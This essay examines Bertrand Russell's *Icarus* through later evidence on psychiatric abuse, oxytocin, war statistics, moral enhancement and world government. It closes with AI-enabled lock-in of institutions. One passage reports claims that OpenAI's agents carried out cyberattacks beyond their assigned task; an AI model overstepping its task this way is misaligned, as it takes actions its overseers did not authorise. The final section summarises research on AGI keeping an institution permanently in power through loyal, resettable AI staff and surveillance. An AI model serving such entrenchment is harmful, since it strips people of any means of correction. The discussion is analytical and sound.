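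Petro Grigorenko, a Soviet general, campaigned for the Crimean Tatars' right to return to the land from which Stalin had deported them. After his arrest in 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent examined him and found him sane. The authorities sent him to Moscow, where a second group diagnosed him with a paranoid condition with "reformist ideas". He spent about five years in confinement. American psychiatrists examined him in 1979, after he had left the country, and found no sign of mental illness.

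The drugs did not produce the loyal citizens described in *Icarus*. Leonid Plyushch, a Ukrainian mathematician, received large doses of haloperidol, a drug for psychosis. He later said that he lost interest first in politics, then in science, and finally in his wife and children. The treatment could suppress his desires but gave him no new ones that were useful to the state, and a government would have trouble getting work from people drugged in this way. Plyushch returned to political campaigning after his release in 1976.

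### Hormones and social feeling

Russell was partly right about sexual desire. In 1952 an English court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of homosexual acts, and he accepted hormone treatment as an alternative to prison. Drugs that block or reduce testosterone generally weaken sexual desire. But rulers who wanted obedience would need to control much more complicated feelings, such as trust and loyalty.

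The hormone oxytocin once seemed a promising way to do this. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that men who inhaled it became more trusting. Each man could send money to a stranger. The researchers tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger could return some of it or keep it all. Of the 29 men who took oxytocin, 45 per cent sent as much as they could, compared with 21 per cent of the 29 who took a placebo.

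Later research has given little support to this result. A review in 2015 found that attempts to repeat it had mostly failed. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues reported no overall effect on trust in a much larger version with 677 men, for which they had published their plan in advance. Biologists have also become less sure of oxytocin's role in animals. In 2023 researchers reported that prairie voles, which usually form lasting pairs, still did so without the normal oxytocin receptor.

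Russell expected scientists to find ways to control emotion, and some drugs can control some emotions. A century later, though, no known substance reliably makes people obedient or able to command. Character seems to depend on many genes and experiences, each with a small effect, so a single injection is unlikely to change it precisely.

In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made Dutch men more generous towards members of their own group, and readier to act against a rival group when they felt threatened by it. This is close to the mixture of submission and ferocity that Russell thought a government would want. But the finding is disputed. The experiments were small, and the failure of the trust result is another reason to doubt it.

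## Rivalry, war and the purposes of rulers

Russell thought people were hostile enough to rival groups without injections to make them so, and that their rulers used this hostility. His third premise is that rulers' purposes are mostly evil, judged by their effect on "the world at large". By that test, a war can be bad even if the winner comes out ahead. A country that seizes a coalfield gains the coal, but its neighbour loses as much, and both lose the lives and money they spent fighting.

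The rulers Russell names suggest what he had in mind. Raymond Poincaré, the French prime minister, had sent troops to occupy the Ruhr in 1923. Lord Curzon, a former viceroy of India, opposed Indian nationalists. Jan Smuts, the prime minister of South Africa, also ruled the former German colony of South West Africa. In 1922 his government used aeroplanes to bomb the Bondelswarts, a people there who had resisted a tax on dogs.

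### Where the extra output went

Russell's main evidence is his history of industrialism, in which higher productivity first supported a larger population, then comfort and finally war. For the last stage, he counts soldiers, munitions workers, diplomats, teachers of patriotism, journalists and many scientists as serving national rivalry, though he admits they do other things too.

The third stage did not last. Since 1924 the world's population has risen from about two billion to more than eight billion, and average incomes have risen several times over. Britain spent about half its national income on the Second World War at the peak, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at 2.5 per cent of output in 2024. Russell seems to have mistaken what happened in the years around a total war for a permanent trend.

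A country can spend a smaller share of its output on arms and still be able to destroy more. If its output grows tenfold and it halves that share, it spends five times as much on arms as before.

### Football teams and oil companies

Russell says that rich and capable people go on competing, even when rivalry makes everyone poorer, because most of them want to win more than they want money. Two football teams could score far more goals if they combined and kicked the ball into each goal in turn, but nobody suggests this, because the point is to beat the other side. He expects an industry such as oil to form two rival groups that cover the world between them. They would make more money by merging, but that "would take the zest out of life". Their owners are so rich that they will risk enormous losses for the pleasure of the contest.

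Russell thinks this becomes dangerous because business organization stops at national borders. Two firms in one country can take a quarrel to court, but firms from different countries can turn to their governments, which have armies, and to the public, which cheers for its own side like a football crowd without understanding the dispute. Russell says economists' rules about wealth hold only where most people think the issue unimportant, and that nations have fought over the issues people do think important. He thinks peace would require at least an agreement between national industries to divide the world's markets and raw materials.

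The oil industry soon provided a counterexample. In 1928 the heads of Standard Oil of New Jersey, Royal Dutch Shell and Anglo-Persian met at Achnacarry Castle in Scotland and secretly agreed to keep their existing shares of the market. The agreement worked badly because other firms undercut it, but three of the world's largest companies had tried to cooperate instead of compete. Many governments have laws against price-fixing because firms so often want to cooperate at their customers' expense.

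Nations fit Russell's account better. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914, and both lost heavily by fighting. But Russell says little about fear, which can produce the same behaviour. Germany's generals worried that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. A government that arms because its neighbour is arming may not want to win anything.

### Collective feeling and the end of slavery

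Russell concludes that collective passions are "mainly evil", and that the strongest are hatred of other groups and rivalry with them. The campaign against slavery is an obvious objection. Well over a million British people, few of whom stood to gain, signed petitions against slavery in 1833, the year Parliament voted to abolish it in most of the empire. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's effort to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. They attributed this effort largely to religious reformers' desire to purify their own society, which is also a collective passion.

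The slave trade also counts against Russell's view that a purely selfish man does less damage than one moved by public spirit. The traders built it mostly to make money. Collective feeling, including hatred of another group, helped to end it. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose against their owners, and within three years France had abolished slavery in its colonies.

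Welfare states had mixed origins. Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in Germany in 1883 partly to draw workers away from the socialists. In Britain, William Beveridge published his plan for social insurance in 1942, when bombing, rationing and a common enemy had strengthened people's sense that they faced hardship together.

Russell's claim that collective passions are "mainly" evil allows for exceptions, and the two world wars strongly support it. But he also describes a useful role for popular passion when he says that it determines the few questions on which party leaders still have to follow their members. Without it, leaders would be even less constrained. His claim is persuasive about hatred between nations but much less so about collective feeling in general.

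### Haldane's argument from intolerable injustice

Haldane accepted that applied science makes bad purposes more harmful, but drew the opposite conclusion to Russell's. He thought science would "magnify injustices until they become too intolerable to be borne", and that ordinary people would then end them.

Haldane first argues that as industries come to depend on one another, a stoppage in one can paralyse a dozen others, so owners will care less about maximising output and more about avoiding interruptions. He thinks capitalists themselves might ask for workers to take over certain key industries to reduce strikes, and that most industries may eventually become key ones. Owners would then lose more than they gained by treating workers badly.

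Haldane's argument about war has the same form. He held that idealists had called for peace and a united world for centuries, but nobody listened while there was any alternative. He credited the League of Nations to scientists such as Joseph Black, August Kekulé and Samuel Langley, whose work on heat, chemistry and flight had helped to make war unbearable. He thought it might take "another world-war or two" to convert the majority to a world state. He predicted that the next war would put everyone on the front line, including the fiercest nationalists, who had stayed well behind it in the last one.

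Haldane admits that such a war might make world organization impossible. He says mankind would then probably have to wait a couple of thousand years for another chance, a very short time to a geologist. He later concedes that such a broad view makes the fate of one's own generation irrelevant.

The argument also depends on who suffers. Railway workers can make an injustice expensive for their employers by stopping the trains, but people whose work nobody needs may find their treatment just as intolerable and have no way to end it. A ruler can often ensure that these are the people who suffer.

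### A defence of mustard gas

A year after *Icarus*, Haldane's *Callinicus* (1925), named after the Syrian who invented Greek fire, defended chemical weapons as more humane than shells. A bomb had severely wounded Haldane in the war, and in 1915 he had breathed chlorine to test respirators. He thought the pain of being gassed was negligible compared with that of a septic shell wound.

Haldane's case rests mostly on casualty figures. Mustard gas, a liquid whose vapour blisters the skin and lungs, injured 150,000 British soldiers and killed fewer than 4,000, or about one in forty. Shells killed about one in three of the people they hit. In March 1918 the Germans fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into an area near Cambrai the size of central London, causing 4,500 casualties but only 50 deaths. Haldane thought a similar attack on London might cause ten times as many casualties if the population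 had gas masks, and he calculated that the same number of high-explosive shells would kill tens of thousands.

Haldane blames ignorance, and professional soldiers' attachment to weapons they understood, for the ban on gas agreed at the Washington Conference. He tells of a general who heard a proposal to use mustard gas in 1915 and asked whether it killed. When the chemist said it would only disable people, the general turned it down. The story counts slightly against Russell's argument, because it shows people in power refusing a weapon that science had offered them. Haldane agrees with Russell about propaganda, however. He says governments will have to persuade the people that a war is just, and that this now seems fairly simple.

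At the end, Haldane says he has been writing a parable. He thinks most applications of science can do harm, but few if any are always evil, and many turn out to be good once people get over their first dislike. *J. B. S. Haldane and Lysenkovschina* (deJong-Lambert, 2017) sums up the book as claiming that prejudice against chemical weapons was only fear of the new. The Spectator's *Chemical Warfare* (1925) called it "a gruesome book".

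The figures were roughly right. According to The Trench, a website on chemical weapons, official British records list 180,983 soldiers as gassed, of whom at most 3.3 per cent died. But armies used gas in addition to shells, and Haldane's plan for a future attack includes "the usual barrage of high explosive shells". The low death rate was also recorded among soldiers who mostly had masks and doctors. Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft over Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, often on people who had neither. The Nazis murdered hundreds of thousands of people in sealed rooms with hydrogen cyanide, which Haldane says the British had given up because it was too weak for the battlefield. As Russell argued, how humane a weapon is depends on what its owner wants to do with it.

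*Callinicus* is also hard to reconcile with *Daedalus*. If, as *Daedalus* suggests, war has to become unbearable before people will abolish it, a weapon that makes war milder should delay its abolition. Haldane had apparently lost some faith in this idea, since he says in *Callinicus* that only a scientific study of the causes of war will prevent it.

### War after 1924

The Second World War confirmed the grimmer part of Haldane's forecast. It killed at least 50 million people, most of them civilians, and bombers reached cities hundreds of miles from any front. The winners then founded the United Nations, which was larger than the League of Nations but was not a world state, and five of them kept a veto over its most important decisions.

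Haldane badly misjudged how soon atomic weapons would arrive. In *Callinicus*, twenty years before the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb, he expected the problem of using the forces inside the atom to remain unsolved when people took holidays on the moon. He wrote that if people could use those forces, he knew of nothing short of "divine intervention" that would save humanity from annihilation.

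No great powers have fought each other since 1945, unless China already counted as one when its troops fought Americans in Korea. Fear of nuclear retaliation is probably part of the reason, which supports Haldane's idea that sufficiently terrible weapons can change how governments behave. But governments changed less than he expected. They kept their independence, continued to quarrel, and went on fighting weaker countries. The rivalry that Russell described also continued, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, far more than anyone needed to deter an attack.

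### Whether war has declined

The long absence of war between great powers might mean that rulers have better purposes than they had in 1924, or it might be luck. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that a person's chance of dying by violence had fallen greatly over the centuries. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb challenged this in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). Using records of conflicts since the first century, they found no evidence that large wars had become rarer or smaller.

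Their argument depends on how widely death tolls vary between wars. If wars ten times as deadly as others are a third as common, they kill more than three times as many people in total. The average death toll therefore depends on a few enormous wars, and the worst may not have happened yet. Large wars also tend to come a long time apart, so Cirillo writes in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

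*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests the point by simulating many histories in which the risk of war never changes. There were five large wars between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Chance alone could produce so few. If large wars broke out at random once every eight years on average, a 64-year period would still have five or fewer about one time in five. Aaron Clauset, who developed this test, estimated in related work that this lower rate would have to last at least another century before it clearly showed a change in the risk of war.

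Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied that nobody could rule out a change after the Second World War without directly comparing the periods before and after it. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) looked for such breaks and found some, including around the world wars and the end of the Cold War. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that countries had started conflicts less often since the Cold War, but that wars, once begun, were as likely to grow very large as they had been two centuries earlier.

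Some of the disagreement is about what to count. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) covers wars from 1816 to 2007 and finds a decline only in deaths as a share of the world's population. A war that killed 10 million people would have killed one person in 200 in 1924 and would kill about one in 800 now. The share measures the danger to each person, which is Pinker's concern. Russell's test is how much good the world loses, so 10 million deaths matter as much now as they would have in 1924.

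There is too little evidence to conclude that rulers have become less warlike. If the risk of a great war has stayed the same while weapons have become far more destructive, the expected harm has grown because, as Russell argued, science increases the power of ruling groups.

### The dispute over slowing AI

In 2026 the companies building the most capable AI systems argued publicly about whether to slow down. In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which says society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in a blog post by Reece, 2026).

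Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

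Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed, but President Trump did not. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States led China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) describes his position as an attempt to keep American dominance with as little regulation as possible.

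Trump sounds like the captain of one of Russell's football teams, but he may want to win for the money and military power, or because he is afraid of losing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, analyse a race driven by fear. They imagine states competing to build AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything, and assume that the first to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Such a race would endanger everyone, because a frightened rival might attack first and the builders might lose control of their system. States that mainly want to survive would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. The invented scores below show how this motive differs from rivalry.

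| What the two countries do | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only A races | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only B races | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If A wants the highest score for itself, it holds back when it trusts B to do the same and races otherwise. If A cares only about its lead, it races whatever B does. An agreement that both sides kept would raise each score from 1 to 4 but leave the lead at zero, so a true rival would see no point in signing. If racing alone scored 5, greed would tempt A to race even against a country it trusted, but A would still rather have an enforceable agreement than a race. Willingness to accept restraint that each side can check therefore distinguishes a country driven by fear or greed from one driven by rivalry.

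By this test the companies do not look much like Russell's oilmen. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Either fear of losing business or love of winning could explain this change. But Amodei and Altman then offered to let outsiders check what they were doing, and Amodei asked for limits that would bind his own company as well as its rivals.

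Anthropic went beyond making offers and gave something up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Amodei called this a substantial delay when leading American companies were "rarely more than a few months apart". It is hard to know how much the delay slowed Anthropic overall. Earlier that month, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

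Money can explain much of this. Business Day noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and each new capability could help justify the price. According to Quartz, Amodei had called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in an essay that January. Money may even explain some of the support for slowing down. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that some executives and investors complain that new rules would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. If they are right, the leading companies would be agreeing to keep their positions, as the oil companies tried to do in 1928.

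Expected gain and the fear of losing it explain the companies' behavior better than a love of rivalry does. Governments' motives are harder to judge. Even Amodei says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants to keep China from getting advanced chips. The US government could allow American companies to follow a common limit, but no authority can impose one on both American and Chinese companies, so organization still stops at the border, as it did in 1924. Axios reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Talks commit neither side to a limit, and a government driven by fear might agree to them as readily as one driven by rivalry. Russell's explanation would look much stronger if either government refused a limit even though it could verify that the other was complying.

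## Two ways out: kindness and world government

Russell considers two ways to stop rulers from using science to do harm. Someone could make rulers kinder, or one group could conquer all the others and have nobody left to fight. His argument depends on rulers having bad purposes, and either change would remove those purposes. He treats making rulers kinder as almost hopeless and calls conquest by one group "the only solid hope".

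### The physiologists' dilemma

Russell has no doubt that the strength of people's kindly impulses depends on physical causes that scientists could discover, and for the sake of argument he supposes these causes lie in the glands. He imagines an international secret society of physiologists kidnapping all the world's rulers on the same day and injecting them with a substance that makes them benevolent. Poincaré would then wish the miners of the Ruhr well, and the American government would feel the same about its political prisoners.

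The plan fails because the physiologists would first have to inject themselves. Otherwise, Russell says, they would rather win titles and fortunes by making army recruits more ferocious. He concludes that only kindliness can save the world, but even if we knew how to produce it, we would not do so "unless we were already kindly".

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "we", which treats humanity as one person who is either kind or unkind. People vary a great deal in kindness, and the plan needs only a few kind physiologists. Some scientists do act on such feelings, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the American atomic bomb project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. But he seems to have been the only scientist who left for moral reasons, and the project went on without him. A kindly minority would have to discover the treatment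 and use it before less kindly colleagues found a military use for the same knowledge. That would be difficult, but not impossible in the way Russell suggests.

People also don't need to be very kind to want to be kinder. A man with a violent temper may ask a doctor for help because he can see that he is hurting his family. If the first dose made him a little kinder, he might be more willing to take a second. Rulers have less reason to ask, since rivalry probably helped them into office.

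A ruler who would refuse treatment alone might accept it if others did too. A benevolent prime minister could be at a disadvantage against a ruthless one, so each would wait for the other to go first. Russell's kidnappers avoid this problem by treating all the rulers on the same day. They would still have to deal with the rulers' successors, who will also be full of rivalry if politics rewards it.

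Two of Russell's examples show that governments can change course without any change in their rulers' characters. President Coolidge freed the last federal prisoners held under America's wartime laws in December 1923, a few months before *Icarus* came out in New York. French voters removed Poincaré's majority in May 1924, partly because he had raised taxes, and the last French troops left the Ruhr in August 1925.

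The Quaker shopkeepers suggest another way out of the dilemma. Russell says other shopkeepers could have adopted fixed prices out of shrewdness, but nobody was shrewd enough. Once the Quakers had grown rich, their competitors could copy them without any moral insight, and by the late nineteenth century department stores were selling at fixed prices to millions of people. Honest behaviour can spread among people who are no more honest than before if it is visibly profitable. This is less likely to work between hostile states, because a country that disarms first may lose territory before anyone has time to copy it.

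Russell soon put more hope in ordinary upbringing. In *On Education* (1926) he argued that children raised without fear would grow up kinder, and the next year he and Dora opened a school. This approach depends on kind parents and teachers, who are easier to find than kind rulers, but it takes a generation to work.

### Moral enhancement

In a 2008 article and the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu revived the idea of treating people's characters. They argue that it is much easier to do great harm than great good, and that science widens the difference, because a small group may soon be able to kill millions of people. They also argue that human moral feelings developed in small communities, so people care most about those near them and about the near future, which is why voters in rich democracies resist sacrifices to limit climate change.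 Persson and Savulescu support moral education, but they also want scientists to look for drugs or genetic methods that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Voters, like Russell's dog, have instincts that suited earlier conditions. But Russell worried mainly about rulers, so he would have needed to treat only a few dozen people. If any malicious person with a laboratory could cause a catastrophe, nearly everyone would need treatment.

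In 2008 Persson and Savulescu suggested that a safe treatment should be compulsory, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to choose it. This raises Russell's dilemma again, since the officials who imposed the treatment would need it as much as anyone. Critics call this the bootstrapping problem. Persson and Savulescu accept that morally imperfect people would have to develop the methods and might misuse them. Moral education has the same problem, since flawed adults have always had to provide it, yet people have still made some moral progress. But a pupil can argue with a teacher and may later reject what the teacher said. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the power that compulsory treatment would give some people over others.

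The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argued in 2019 that if compulsory moral enhancement is justified, governments should carry it out secretly. His proposal was serious, but it resembles Russell's joke about the secret society. The dispute remains theoretical because no drug for moral enhancement exists, and the disappointing research on oxytocin suggests that one will be hard to find.

### Schiller's *Tantalus*

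*Tantalus or The Future of Man*, by the Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller (1924), offered an alternative in the same series as *Icarus*. Schiller describes a dream in which Tantalus, whom the gods punished by keeping food and water just out of his reach, tries to pick fruit from the Tree of Knowledge. One fruit bursts and covers him in blood-red juice. Another gives off a heavy yellow-green vapour, which readers in 1924 would have recognised as poison gas. Better fruit grows higher up, but his monstrous feet stop him climbing.

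Schiller thinks humans stopped improving biologically about 30,000 years ago. Since then, language and writing have let each generation inherit the previous one's knowledge, but babies are still born with the same passions. This helps explain why, as Russell says, science does not give people better purposes.

Schiller first considers Christian ethics, which he thinks would be practical, since rabbits survive better than tigers. But nearly two thousand years of preaching have not improved people, and he expects the churches to oppose any attempt to practise it. He also distrusts pills and injections, because new drugs such as cocaine had so far brought new vices. His own remedy is eugenics, because he believes that society promotes able people into classes that have too few children, and so gradually loses their ability. Because eugenics would be slow, he also hopes for a more practical psychology,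 though he says little about how it would work.

Russell warned that officials would use eugenics against their opponents. Schiller replies that this could happen if a government introduced eugenics quietly, by administrative order, but that such a scheme would be too weak to achieve much. He thinks a serious reform would need an educated and enthusiastic public. People would follow each experiment closely, correct mistakes and tolerate differences, because nobody could know in advance which type of person was best.

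Sweden's sterilization programme counts against him, since elected governments ran it for forty years without the public correcting it. Measured intelligence also rose in many countries during the twentieth century, although his theory predicted a decline. Like Russell's injections, his remedy requires people to have the qualities it is supposed to produce. He describes people as foolish, credulous and cruel, yet they would have to become patient experimenters before eugenics had improved them. He relies on education to change them, although he complains that educational systems become the chief enemies of education.

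### Peace by conquest

Russell's second way out is world government. He argues that the planet has a fixed size but inventions keep increasing the most efficient size for an organization, so it will soon be technically possible to run the world as one economic unit. Two rival groups may then fight for control. The winner will be tyrannical at first and will suppress liberty for fear of revolt. Once it has crushed the first half-dozen revolts, the losers will give up hope and accept a subordinate place. The rulers will then feel secure and become "less tyrannical and less energetic". With no rivals left, they will work less hard and demand less hard work from others. In time, a more thorough democracy than any in 1924 might become possible.

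In his conclusion, Russell suggests the United States as the conqueror. But in his last sentence he says that, in view of "the sterility of the Roman Empire", the collapse of civilization might be preferable. He faults Rome for being sterile rather than cruel, so he may doubt that even a mild world government would produce anything worth having.

Russell expected world government to come by conquest because he thought people too foolish to unite by agreement. Haldane had hoped that unbearable wars would persuade them to. More recent writers have often imagined a gradual route. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, reports that Alexander Wendt, a leading theorist of international relations, considers a world government "inevitable". Old enemies in the European Union have given up some sovereignty without being conquered, though members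 can take it back, as Britain did when it left in 2020.

### Russell and the atomic bomb

The situation Russell had imagined partly came about in 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, he wrote that an international authority should control the new weapon. That November he warned the House of Lords that scientists might use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion in hydrogen.

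By 1946 Russell was arguing that the rest of the world should insist on international control of atomic energy, even if that meant war with the Soviet Union. He thought the Soviet government would probably give way. If it did not, he thought a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid complete ruin, because only one side would have atomic bombs.

Russell was less optimistic in a May 1948 letter to Walter Marseille, an American. He expected Soviet troops to overrun Western Europe, and thought the Americans might have to bomb the region to win it back. He still considered the war worth fighting, because it would destroy communism and establish a world government. That November, newspapers reported that he had urged an attack on the Soviet Union in a talk at Westminster School, but he denied it.

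In 1953 Russell denied ever having supported a preventive war. An American magazine printed his letter to Marseille the following year, and in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had favoured threatening war and said he did not repent of it. Scholars still disagree about what to call his policy. His defenders point out that he wanted war only if the Soviet government refused international control. But such a threat works only if the person making it is prepared to start a war, and the letter shows that he was.

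The policy follows naturally from *Icarus*, since Russell was willing to accept a terrible war and a harsh peace to prevent something worse. His prediction that Stalin would give way is doubtful. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in 1946, although nobody had backed it with a threat of war. The United States also had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. Its leaders never tried to rule the world with them, perhaps because they lacked the means. If they were also unwilling, rulers are less fond of domination than Russell thought.

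The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and within a few years both it and the United States were testing hydrogen weapons. Russell concluded that neither side could now gain anything worthwhile by winning a war. In July 1955 he published a manifesto signed by ten others, including Rotblat, the French communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, and Albert Einstein, who had signed it a few days before his death. It urged governments to recognise that war could not achieve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. Russell still believed that peace would require limits on national sovereignty, but he no longer wanted one side to impose them. In 1924 he had said that passion stops people from seeing their own interest, but he now hoped that the danger was plain enough for both communists and anti-communists to see.

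### Whether secure rulers grow milder

Russell's hope for a conqueror depends on the claim that secure rulers become less tyrannical. He returned to this claim in *Power* (1938), where he says that a long-established government feels safe, so it does not search everywhere for traitors and avoids much political persecution. But custom protects its old injustices, which can be worse than anything a new government would dare to impose. He compares the Terror of the French Revolution, carried out by insecure new rulers, with the forced labour that French peasants owed under the old monarchy.

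This improves on *Icarus* by separating two kinds of harm. Rulers who persecute people out of fear may stop when they feel safe, but rulers who profit from other people's labour have no such reason to stop. A review in The Spectator (1938) quotes Russell's list of cases in which the strong used "naked power" against defenceless victims, including the slave trade and the exploitation of the Congo. King Leopold's agents in the Congo wanted rubber and had little to fear from the villagers they mutilated.

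Russian history gives the claim some support. In *Symptoms of Orwell's 1984*, Russell calls it an illusion that the Soviet government, for all its defects, was better than the tsarist one. Under the tsars, he says, exiles in Siberia had considerable freedom, educated Russians could travel abroad, and people who opposed the government risked milder punishments. But the tsars were hardly secure, since revolutionaries killed Alexander II in 1881. They may have been milder partly because they had fewer police and worse communications.

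The claim is also hard to test, because nobody can measure how secure a ruler feels. Stalin had defeated all his main rivals by the early 1930s, yet his police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Russell could say Stalin still felt insecure, but if every act of cruelty is taken as proof that a ruler was afraid, no evidence could count against the claim.

Rome provides a longer test. It crushed revolts in Gaul, Britain and Judaea, and most of its provinces then stayed quiet for long periods. In 212 it gave citizenship to nearly all its free inhabitants. But the emperors never brought back meaningful elections, and their courts increasingly punished poor citizens in ways once reserved for slaves.

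Secure rulers have little reason to share power. Acemoglu has also argued, with the economist James Robinson, that Western European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century largely because they feared revolution. If this is right, Russell's path to democracy leaves out its main cause, because people who have given up hope of rebelling cannot frighten rulers into extending the vote.

In *Review of Russell's Power*, Orwell (1939) agreed that the main problem of the time was how to tame power, but complained that Russell offered only "a pious hope" that things would improve. Russell had pointed out that every earlier tyranny had fallen and saw no reason to think Hitler's would last longer. He also thought dictators' lies put their followers at a disadvantage against people who knew the facts. Orwell replied that rulers might deceive their followers without deceiving themselves, and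 that radio and state-controlled education could make such a society stable. Hitler fell six years later, but only because he was defeated by foreign armies, which a world government would not face.

### Losing the outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan develops this point in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake its people, with an official ideology, a single party and police terror. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought such states down. Caplan thinks the main totalitarian states could have lasted much longer.

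Caplan argues that communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Both men ruled until they died. Nikita Khrushchev then killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers, while Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Caplan says the new leaders could have continued the old policies but no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for them.

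Russell might take this as support, since both regimes became milder without losing a war. But Caplan thinks the most important reason was probably that officials saw people living better in freer countries and lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to catch up with and nothing better for its officials to compare it with. The softening Russell expected may therefore depend on an outside world, which his plan would abolish.

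Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years, and last at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most about a 20 per cent chance, because a quarter of 20 per cent is 5 per cent. He admits that the numbers involve a good deal of guesswork. In a post on Econlib (2008), he repeated his warning that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe.

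Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin as a democracy, but might decay when no free country was left outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who disliked its policies would have nowhere to move to.

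The strongest reply is that separate states are dangerous too. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, accepts that government carries risks but says anarchy does as well. Caplan's 0.1 per cent leaves out the chance that independent countries will destroy one another, which was Russell's main fear. Someone who thought such a war nearly certain might reasonably accept a 25 per cent risk of lasting tyranny, though it would be foolish to accept that risk if war seemed unlikely.

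### AI and lock-in

AI might remove the two sources of change that Russell and Caplan describe, which are that rulers eventually relax and that totalitarians eventually die. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human, and they use "lock-in" for a point after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely.

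The first step is to preserve the founders' goals. Computers can copy information almost without error and store it in many places. An institution could preserve AI systems, or perhaps copies of human minds, and consult them, rather than a written constitution, about how the founders would have wanted it to handle a new situation.

The institution would then need a loyal staff. Rulers now have to rely on people with desires of their own, but AGI could do all the work the institution needed to survive. If some systems changed their goals as they learned, the institution could reset them or let many copies vote. If each copy independently had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, a majority of 11 copies would go wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Voting would not help much if all the copies shared a fault, so the institution would also have to test them.

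Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to watch anyone who might threaten it.

They only partly disagree with Caplan's emphasis on succession. They cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power just four years longer if nobody aged. Many dictators lose power long before old age. Stalin and Mao did not, so the average is probably a poor guide to them, and AI systems would not age in any case.

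Russell expected secure rulers to become lazy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution stable enough to last a few decades could spend them making itself more stable. They also think it might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. Such a government could leave private life largely alone and still never allow anyone to replace it, so people might get Russell's "tolerable existence" without the democracy he hoped would follow.

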